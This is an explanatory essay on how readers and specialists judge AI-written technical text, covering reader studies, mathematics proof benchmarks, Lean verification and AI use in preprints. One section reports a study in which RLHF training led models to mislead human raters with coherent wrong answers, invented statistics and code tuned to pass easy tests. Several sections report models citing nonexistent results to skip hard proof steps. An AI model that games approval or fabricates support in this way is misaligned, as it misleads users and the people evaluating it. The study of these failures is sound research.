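The most famous experiment of this kind tested the hypothesis, as summarised in Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect*, that experienced students can feel they have learned something from an impressive lecture whose content is irrelevant, contradictory and meaningless. In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired a professional actor, introduced him as "Dr. Fox" and had him lecture to educators and mental-health professionals, who rated him favourably. The experiment is also the weakest of its kind, because it had no second lecture with real content for comparison, so the ratings can't show how much the content mattered.

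FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, Peer and Babad's *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), with a "mixed" outcome. One criticism of the original study was that people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Education Week (2014) reports that the replication therefore reworded the questions from positive to negative and warned some students about this tendency. The students still rated Dr. Fox favourably, but the replication ruled out the claim that the lecture had given its audience an illusion of learning.

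People can enjoy a lecture without believing that it taught them anything, so a favourable rating doesn't prove that they were deceived. Similarly, users can like a chatbot's answer without thinking it is true. In the better studies of AI text, researchers ask users whether they think the answer is true.

### Longer explanations of the same answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, on which people without special training score about 35%, and others saw trivia questions. Each answer came with the model's explanation. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now out of date.

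The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. For both models and readers, they calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while readers of their normal explanations scored about 0.6. The models' internal confidence therefore contained usable information about their reliability, but their explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

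A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Some readers saw a long explanation, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Others saw a short one of 24 to 34 words, or just a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Readers were more confident when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their score for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference.

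Readers were also overconfident, but the choice of questions probably exaggerates this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were only 50% to 63% accurate. A reader who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident on these questions. The choice of questions is a less likely explanation for the low discrimination scores, because those depend only on how readers ranked the answers.

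Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at judging the model's answers. This is weak evidence about real specialists, since the study relied on self-ratings and recruited from the general public.

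### Programmers and ChatGPT

Programmers can check answers more easily than most readers because they can run the code. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, first checked the answers that ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, gave to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. Of the incorrect answers, 54% had conceptual errors, mostly from misunderstanding the question, 36% had factual errors and 28% had faulty code. Only 12% of them misused terminology, which is about 6% of all the answers. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but the study is still useful because few others have counted errors of terminology separately from errors of substance in the same texts.

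Twelve programmers, most of them students, compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They had 20 minutes for up to eight questions and could search the web and run code, but could not consult ChatGPT or Stack Overflow. They failed to recognise ChatGPT's wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven of the 12 attributed this to the logical, comprehensive and readable explanations, and six to their own lack of expertise. A statistical test found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing an error, though with only 12 people it could have missed quite a strong one.

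Recognising ChatGPT's answers did not protect the programmers from its errors. They correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT 81% of the time, but they still preferred its answer in 35% of cases, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Choosing among ChatGPT's answers at random would have produced a wrong one about 63% of the time, because it was wrong on five of the eight questions.

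### Training a model to win approval

The section on theory raised the possibility that preference training improves a model's manner more than its accuracy when raters cannot check the content. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared the output of two small models, each with 7 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of preference training.

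In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the stories, but these averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people 15 minutes to read. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run tests.

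The researchers trained the story model with two reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. One was trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programs, they gave the reward for passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly used simple tests.

| Task and reward | Readers' approval | Readers' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
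|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. After the first kind of training, readers were wrong more than half the time. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since they used the full three minutes on stories and spent slightly longer on programs than before.

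After training, the model's wrong answers were more coherent. Before, a response sometimes began with arguments for one answer and ended with arguments for the other, which readers noticed. After training, responses supported one answer throughout, and the invented evidence was more believable. One reader accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of made-up economic statistics. The faulty programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions, and some passed every test the students wrote. Training had raised coherence without raising factual reliability, which made the errors harder to find.

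Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, object that the training was not standard. They examined the code and found that the reward models never received the stories. The model being trained received only the opening, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When they reran the training, the model learned to choose the same answer letter about 98% of the time and argue for it. Their full account, published by ICLR Blogposts, also reports that roughly a third of the programming problems were cut short.

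They then repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and complete stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, most of that gain disappeared, but accuracy did not fall as it had in their rerun of the original. The newer model or the reasoning step must therefore account for part of the difference. They did not repeat the human study or correct the programming experiment.

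The criticism of Wen and colleagues' explanation of the cause is convincing. Their experiment cannot show how much ordinary preference training misleads people, because a model that cannot know the answer can only learn to sound right. Their measurements of readers are still useful, because the experiment accidentally tested what happens when neither the model nor its rater can check the content. The resulting text misled careful readers. The corrected run shows that accuracy improves when both have the information. Both results fit the earlier prediction about raters, although the raters during training were programs.

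### Form as a substitute for content

In all these studies, readers who could not check the content judged the form instead. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other features that make explanations appealing, including more causes and an empty label for the thing being explained. Using such cues is sensible as long as they occur more often in sound texts than in unsound ones. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a cue should change a reader's mind:

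odds after seeing the form = odds before × P(form | sound) / P(form | unsound)

Suppose a reader thinks a technical explanation is equally likely to be sound or unsound. If 90% of sound explanations are polished and only 30% of unsound ones are, polish triples the odds that an explanation is sound, and the reader should be 75% confident in a polished one. Now suppose a model writes the explanations, and 99% of the sound ones and 95% of the unsound ones are polished. Polish then raises the probability only from 50% to 51%, but a reader who still assumes the earlier rates will be 75% confident.

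The figures are invented, but they illustrate why the habit is hard to break. It used to work, and readers can't tell from the text that it no longer does. Specialists can judge the content without the cue, which would explain why neuroscience experts gave no extra credit for irrelevant brain science.

Current models make far fewer mistakes than those in the experiments, which helps readers even if they are no better at judging answers. If a reader accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, and half of a model's answers are wrong, then 44% of the answers the reader accepts are wrong. If only 5% of the model's answers are wrong, this falls to 3.9%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the model, since the reader's own scrutiny only reduces the error rate from 5% to 3.9%. The reader still depends on the model almost as much as before.

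### What helps

General warnings seem to do little. Warning students about their tendency to agree did not lower their ratings of Dr. Fox. Kabir and colleagues considered ChatGPT's standing notice about inaccurate information too generic and wanted each answer to include a level of uncertainty.

Steyvers and colleagues had three models write explanations that began with a phrase saying the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Readers' confidence followed these phrases closely. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate a model that reports its uncertainty accurately. Readers' confidence moved closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones with all three models. Their own answers were no more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell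 a non-specialist what the right one is. Stated uncertainty is therefore most useful to someone who can postpone a decision or ask an expert. It also depends on the model's internal confidence being well founded, because a wrong answer misleads readers more when the model states high confidence in it.

In two studies, readers with access to sources still missed many errors. The readers in Wen and colleagues' story task could consult the source but accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers. The model sometimes supported these answers with real passages taken out of context, so a reader who looked up the quotation would have found it. The programmers who judged ChatGPT's answers could search documentation and run code, but they missed two in five errors. Neither study had a group without sources, so sources may have helped somewhat. Readers had little time in both studies, and a link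 to the exact passage that answers the question might help more than a whole document.

Comparing two explanations helps readers more when the explanations look alike. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure*, people who compared two explanations usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Someone who compares a chatbot's polished answer with an engineer's two-line reply could likewise choose the chatbot's answer when it is the worse one.

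Hearing an opposing argument has improved judges' accuracy most clearly. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), judges answered questions about stories they could not read in full. They were right 84% of the time after two people who knew the story argued for different answers, and 74% of the time when they questioned one person, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), the debaters were language models, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

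These questions had two possible answers, one of them right, and the debaters could quote the story. Technical disputes are often less clear-cut. To rebut the claim that ion engines suit launches, an opponent need only point out that the mining ship's engine produces 0.6 newtons of thrust and the ship weighs 29,400 newtons, which any reader can compare. But if the dispute is over whether the rocket equation uses ln or log10, each side can present a formula, and a reader who can't follow the derivation needs a textbook or a worked example to decide between them.

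## What specialists find when they grade AI technical writing

Specialists can check content that other readers have to take on trust. Mathematicians can do this most conclusively, because two experts who read the same proof closely will usually agree on whether it holds. Experts in most other fields could still disagree about the quality of the data. A proof is also a good test of coherence, since its purpose is to show that a conclusion follows from its premises.

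### Ten unpublished lemmas

In February 2026, a team of eleven mathematicians started First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the first batch consisted of ten lemmas, which are intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem. The lemmas came from the team's unreleased papers, and anyone could try to prove them within a week. An internal OpenAI model appeared to prove five. Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, appeared to prove six, though experts disagreed about one of the six. Together, the two systems solved about eight. In the team's own trials, the best public models had solved two.

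These counts are rough, because First Proof did not grade the answers. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) also reports that staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI at first thought its proof of problem 2 was probably correct, but accepted after outside analysis that it was wrong.

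Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not part of the project, told Scientific American that the models had also produced thousands of pages of garbage. The models would cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, a member of the First Proof team, said of such errors, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" A referee who takes fluency as a sign of expertise can skim the routine parts of a human proof, but can't safely do so with a model's proof.

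### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test. Mathematicians from different fields contributed ten problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. The organisers ran every system themselves, with one attempt per problem, a 24-hour limit and no human help. The four systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call public models many times and check the results. Errors in OpenAI's service prevented one harness from submitting a solution to one problem, which left 39 solutions.

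Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written each one, and each solution had two or three referees. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. When it contained an error, the revisions counted as minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone reviewing the fix. A correct and comprehensible proof could not fall below this grade, however bad its writing or references. These were the editors' decisions:

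| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, but 22 of the 39 solutions failed. At least five of the failed solutions were presented as only partial. Software faults also disrupted Momus's run. The problems were harder than most users' questions. The organisers had first tried them on several leading models, and none solved any of them within half an hour.

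The best solutions were very good. ProofCouncil's proof for problem 5, about a heat equation with random noise, used a different approach from the human authors' proof and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

Spending more did not always help. The UCLA harness, built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, cost $4,799, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone, but each passed five problems. Grading also took a lot of experts' time. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the referees met for two days to do work that normally takes half a year or more for a single proof, so they may have missed some errors, though they had the advantage of a known human solution to each problem.

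### The hard step asserted

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the solutions tended to cover routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest one. The model would write that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cite a paper that did not contain the claim. For example, the referees found ChatGPT's attempt at problem 8 generally lucid, but in place of the crucial step it had one vague paragraph citing important works that were irrelevant to the claim.

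In problem 4, set by Larry Guth of MIT, ChatGPT used a false citation in place of a proof. It stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially equivalent to the result it had to prove, attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of one of Guth's papers, and deduced the answer from it. The paper contains no such statement. The deduction was valid, so an automatic check of whether the conclusion follows from the premises would have passed it. A reader could recognize the error only by opening the paper or already knowing that the result was new.

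Some errors were very short. Problem 5 was whether a random process can have more than one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT cited a theorem that holds for almost every starting point as if it held for all of them. "Almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero, and handling those exceptions was the main difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error.

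For problem 3, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness both relied on lemmas that do not appear in the sources they cited. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA harness's lemmas. They also noted that even a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would amount to a form of an open conjecture.

A careful non-specialist could have caught at least one of the failures. Momus's answer to problem 4 began with two inequalities about a pair of four-dimensional boxes. Enlarging both boxes by a factor c multiplies the left side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every scale. This check is like comparing the units on the two sides of a physics formula.

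Good use of terms was a poor guide to whether a proof worked. ChatGPT's lucid answer to problem 8 failed. The UCLA harness's answer to problem 7 passed, although it used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. ProofCouncil's answer to the same problem was essentially flawless, but the referees had to work out what "graph with poles" meant. Some of the weakest answers got both the terms and the argument wrong. For problem 10, which asked for a proof that certain algebras are "properly proximal", Momus made up a definition of the property and cited in support a paper written before anyone had defined the property for algebras of that kind.

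Some of the specialist vocabulary in the solutions to Problem 2 came from a published proof. The problem is a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz of Brown University published in 2025. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, in places line by line. They reused terms such as "T-patterns" and his labels B, T, D and H, and two of the three never cited his paper. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a human who submitted such a solution would have faced a charge of plagiarism. The proofs were still correct, because the systems had successfully adapted Schwartz's argument as well as his terms.

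### From June to October

Newer systems did much better. On 14 October, First Proof (2026) released the results for a third batch of ten problems. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on newer models, solved nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself at a total cost of $36. In June, ProofCouncil had passed six and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro five, though the problems were different, so these numbers are not an exact measure of progress. Each problem in the third batch was solved by at least one system. A harness built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none, and every solution it submitted contained major errors.

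The scoring also changed. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) reports that referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. A missing answer scored zero, so a system could score higher by not answering than by submitting a bad proof.

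Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to answer five problems. Three of the five solutions it submitted were correct, compared with seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten. Siege's abstentions spared the referees some work, but the proofs it submitted were no more likely to be right than Astra's. With so few problems, the difference in accuracy could easily be chance.

Writing and citation improved less than correctness. The referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition. With the strongest systems, a specialist is now less likely to find a false proof than a correct one that is badly explained or fails to credit earlier work.

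### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof can also be correct and miss the question. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, found many such proofs when Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, a website kept by Thomas Bloom listed 700 of these problems as open. Aletheia attempted all of them, and its built-in AI verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded the 212. They left 12 undecided, often because the question was too open-ended, and gave a definite grade to 200:

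| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 6.5% |

The AI verifier had passed all of these answers, yet more than two-thirds of the 200 with a definite grade were wrong. The study gives no success rate for all 700 problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that some of the 13 successes were already in the literature and that some problems on the list were not really open. In the latest version of the study, only four of the 13 are new. The count of new solutions fell from nine as the researchers found earlier solutions, not because the proofs were wrong.

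In most of the 50 technically correct answers, Aletheia misinterpreted notation or definitions. It did not have the website's conventions, and it often chose a valid but unintended meaning of a term. One such term was "convolution", a way of combining two functions f and g on the whole numbers. Additive convolution sums f(a)g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n, while Dirichlet convolution sums it over all pairs with ab = n. When n is 6, the first includes the pair 2 and 4, and the second includes 2 and 3. A specialist would accept either use of the word, so a proof about the wrong kind of convolution could score perfectly for term accuracy and coherence and still be useless to the person who asked.

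Other mismatches came from Erdős's own papers. Problem 75 is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some pairs. A graph's chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to give joined points different colours. The problem asks for a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, but whose finite parts all contain large groups of points with no lines between them. Erdős also meant the graph to have only ℵ₁ points, but he left out that condition in one paper, and the website copied that version.

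Aletheia solved the problem as posted, and another Google DeepMind model solved a stronger version using a graph with more than ℵ₁ points. The researchers did not learn that a condition was missing until they consulted outside experts. Checking the proofs more carefully would not have revealed it.

Other collections of problems have similar traps. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, dropped one form of Vaught's conjecture, the claim that the number of countable models of a logical theory is never strictly between countable infinity and the number of points on a line. The continuum hypothesis states that no such number exists, so assuming it immediately proves this form of the conjecture without revealing anything about models.

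Experts can disagree on whether a proof is complete. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to problem 1051, which justified one important step by citing "standard comparison theorems". Four accepted this and one thought it wasn't rigorous enough, and they still disagreed after discussing it. The researchers published a proof from a different run instead.

### What a proof checker guarantees

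Formal verification removes this kind of disagreement. The author writes the proof as code in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules. Lean lets authors mark a gap with the placeholder "sorry" and add their own axioms, so a reviewer also lists the axioms that the finished theorem depends on. If only Lean's three standard axioms appear, the proof has no gaps. If a model skips a hard step by calling it standard, or cites a theorem that does not exist, the proof fails these checks.

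*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) shows how this can help someone outside the field. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had written a 60-page argument that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A journal reviewer thought the argument very likely contained an error, but did not look for it, and suggested writing the proof in Lean with the help of AI agents.

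One step of the manuscript relied on certain polynomials not being squares of other polynomials, when it needed them never to take square values. The first condition does not imply the second, since t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial but equals 1, a square number, at t = 0. Lean did not identify this mistake. To continue, Fukui had to write the missing claim as a separate hypothesis, and could then see that the manuscript did not prove it.

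AI systems now produce formally verified proofs of major results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that on 1 August OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean certificates. Larger results followed. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes OpenAI's machine-checked Lean refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. In November, as Scott Aaronson reported on his blog, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs, with Lean versions, of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture P ≠ NP.

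On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, written with Claude, as a four-page note and more than 17 million lines of Lean. According to Fukui, within a day dozens of people had rebuilt it on their own computers and several independently written checkers had accepted it. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, then certified both the statement and the proof.

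These results show that language models can do more than imitate mathematical writing. But they don't show how often a model's ordinary prose is right, because the kernel rejects failed attempts and people release only the successes. The First Proof results are a better guide to whether a proof is correct when a model has written it in ordinary prose and nobody has formalised it.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

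The kernel checks that a proof proves the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement means what they intended. Fukui gives an example from the Riemann Hypothesis, the conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function have real part ½, except the known ones at the negative even numbers. The function is undefined at 1, but Lean assigns every function a value everywhere, and an early version of the formal statement did not exclude that point. If the assigned value had been zero, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis. The value turned out to be about −0.98, and Mathlib's current statement excludes the point.

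Experts had written and checked this statement before Alpöge's proof existed, and two separate tools confirmed that his theorem matched it. Few problems have a statement as well tested as this one. On 6 October, OpenAI released preprints on 372 open problems, and 42% of them had a complete Lean certificate. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

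Reviewers of a formal statement also have to check the definitions behind it. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes an audit of a project that seeks faster ways to multiply whole numbers. The project's theorems put an upper limit on the number of steps a certain kind of machine needs to multiply. If the formal definition of the machine allowed it to multiply two long numbers in a single step, the theorems would be easy to prove and worthless. The auditors compared the definition with the standard one and found that the two matched.

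The original wording may also be vague enough to formalise in more than one way. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that when an AI system produced a Lean proof for the problem, the website's wording was vague and Erdős's intention was unclear. Feng and colleagues argue that an expert still has to decide whether a verified proof addresses the intended problem. Reading a statement and its definitions is usually much less work than reading the proof, so formal verification still saves the expert most of the effort.

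### Correct proofs that people struggle to follow

Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding his own proof, so he released only the Lean code and a short note. Within five days, a rewrite had cut the code to 112,827 lines. One of the first guides for human readers ran to 265 pages and reduced the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why it is true. Until someone understands the method, mathematicians cannot apply it to another problem.

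The same difficulty arises with short proofs in ordinary prose. All three referees for problem 6 in First Proof's second batch found the solutions by ChatGPT and the UCLA harness correct and complete. One said ChatGPT's solution followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Another found the UCLA harness's arguments hard to check line by line because they were so interleaved and unmotivated. The proofs were coherent, since each conclusion followed, but a reader could verify every step without learning why the theorem was true.

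Mathematicians can sometimes simplify a technical proof quickly. The Komlós conjecture concerns lists of vectors, each of length at most 1. It states that each vector can be given a plus or minus sign so that no coordinate of the sum exceeds a fixed constant in absolute value, however long the list. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes the first proof as quite technical, with a constant of about 7.5. An AI-assisted proof improved this to about 6.9. Other mathematicians then found that they could drop many of the advanced techniques if they did not need the best constant, and a later proof is elementary enough to explain step by step.

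### Errors in answers about scientific papers

Most technical writing makes claims about events and measurements, which no kernel can check. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, studied how scientists judge this kind of text. They built a system that answers questions about scientific papers by looking up passages in them. Three experienced researchers assessed its answers about papers they had written. The team identified 20 patterns of error in seven categories from 68 questions and answers, then tested and refined them with ten more scientists.

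In one example, a scientist asked how a team had tested an array of microphones before deploying it. The model gave a place and a year, and said that only eight of the 185 microphones needed replacing. The scientist called the answer accurate but incomplete because it left out the main initial test, from which the team learned most of its lessons. The scientist also noted a chronological error. A model developer who assessed the same answer noted only that it lacked detail and important information.

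Everything in this answer was accurate, so it would have passed a claim-by-claim check. A referee can usually point to the wrong or missing step in a failed proof, but here the only sign of the problem was a missing test, which a reader would notice only if they already knew about it. Experts can also recognise when an answer reverses the order of two developments, misstates what caused what in an experiment or merges two theories that only look alike, even when the answer uses the field's terms correctly.

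Some patterns resemble those in the mathematics. The schema includes fabricated citations, invented technical terms and failures to combine several papers properly.

The ten scientists noticed incorrect and incomplete answers without help. The schema appeared to help them find subtler hallucinations and citation errors they had overlooked, even though the answers were about their own papers. A second careful look might have revealed some of these errors anyway. The scientists also differed on which kinds of error mattered most, so two of them could grade the same answer differently without either being wrong about the facts.

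## What happens in journals, preprint servers and other real uses

In November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for science. Ross Taylor and colleagues had trained the model, which had up to 120 billion parameters, on more than 48 million papers, textbooks and sets of lecture notes. Users could ask it for a literature review, an encyclopedia article or an answer to a technical question. Meta withdrew the demo after about three days.

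Galactica was fairly good at formulas for its time. In the developers' own tests, it produced the right equation 68.2% of the time, compared with 49.0% for GPT-3. It was much worse at attributing work to the right people. When Michael Black, a computer-vision researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked about topics in his own field, it cited a nonexistent paper, with a code repository and the name of a real researcher. Black said the answers were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative. Other users got it to write an encyclopedia article on the history of bears in space.

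The demo's website had warned that the model's text could sound confident but be subtly wrong, particularly on highly technical subjects. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared the model to driver assistance, which helps a driver who stays in charge, and complained that people had misused it for fun. The comparison is reasonable for someone like Black, who could see that the paper was invented. But a student who asks for an article on an unfamiliar subject can't correct its errors, and anyone who later reads the article elsewhere won't see the warning.

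Unlike Galactica's text about bears, much of the AI-written text that scientists now publish is not nonsense. A paper can be sound even if a model supplied its wording. A paper can also be weak, adding little or supporting its claims poorly, without being false. Most of the evidence from scientific publishing concerns AI wording or weakness, and only a little concerns nonsense.

### Two million preprints

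*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online, usually before peer review. The preprints dated from January 2018 to June 2024 and came from arXiv (mostly mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and humanities).

To detect AI use, the researchers took abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They then counted how often each word appeared in sentences of each kind. If a word appears in 1 human sentence in 1,000 and 20 rewritten ones in 1,000, finding it makes a sentence 20 times as likely to come from the model, other things being equal. For each later abstract, they chose the value of α between 0 and 1 that maximised the sum, over its sentences x, of

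log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)].

P(x) is the probability of the sentence's words in human text, Q(x) is their probability in rewritten text, and α estimates the share of AI-modified sentences. A preprint counted as AI-assisted if α was above 0.1. This threshold is low enough to include a preprint whose author wrote the abstract and asked a model to polish a few sentences. The method can't distinguish that case from one where the model wrote everything, and it doesn't measure whether the sentences are true.

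An author counted as an adopter from the month of their first AI-assisted preprint. The researchers compared adopters with similar authors who never posted an AI-assisted preprint. They left out the core subfields of AI because research there was growing fast anyway. After adoption, authors' monthly output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to the comparison group.

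Authors who probably wrote in a second language gained most. For researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, the increase was 43.0% on arXiv, 88.9% on SSRN and 89.3% on bioRxiv. For those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. Software inferred ethnicity from names with about 85% accuracy, so these groups only approximate non-native and native speakers. Still, one would expect this pattern if models mainly save people the work of writing in English.

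The increases may not all be due to AI. An adopter's first month includes at least one preprint by definition, while the comparison authors were given random starting dates that could fall in a month with no preprints. Someone in a productive spell also posts more papers, so they have more chances of being detected as an adopter. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of adoption may depend on productivity and do not claim to have identified a cause. The extra preprints could also come from dividing the same research into smaller papers.

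AI use was also associated with wider reading. Adopters were 11.9% more likely to cite books, although the difference was not significant on SSRN. The works they cited were about four and a half months newer on average and had slightly fewer citations. This is some evidence against the worry that models would lead everyone to cite the same famous papers.

### When complex prose stopped being a good sign

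The study also tested whether polished writing still tells a reader anything about the research. It measured the complexity of each abstract with a standard readability formula, reversed so that harder text scores higher:

complexity = 1.015 × (words / sentences) + 84.6 × (syllables / words) − 206.835.

If two abstracts both average 25 words per sentence, but their words average 1.8 syllables in one and 2.0 in the other, their scores are about −29 and −12. An author can therefore raise the score by choosing longer words, without changing the research.

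As a proxy for quality, the researchers recorded whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex abstracts went with a higher chance of publication among preprints without detected AI use, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted ones, which were more complex on average. The pattern was the same for syllables per word alone, for participial clauses and for promotional language. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. This check matters because the conference reviewed all those papers at about the same time, whereas a preprint from spring 2024 had only weeks to get published.

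Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI language often disguises weak research, but their data also fit other explanations. Reviewers may recognise ornate AI prose and mark it down regardless of the quality of the research. Complex language may also indicate that the model wrote more of the text, since a careful author would edit out some of the padding. In that case, the weaker papers would be those whose authors took less care in general.

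Polished writing used to be a sign of a good paper. Whatever the cause, it no longer is, as in the calculation about polish in the section on readers. Failure to be published may mean that a paper is weak, but it doesn't show that the claims are false. Journals reject some true papers for being dull and accept some false ones, and the study did not check any claims. Its data also end in June 2024, before models that reason at length, so the figures for current models could be quite different.

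### arXiv limits the number of papers

Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled between September 2016 and September 2024, from 9,869 to 20,569, then nearly doubled again in two years. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, and that these generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

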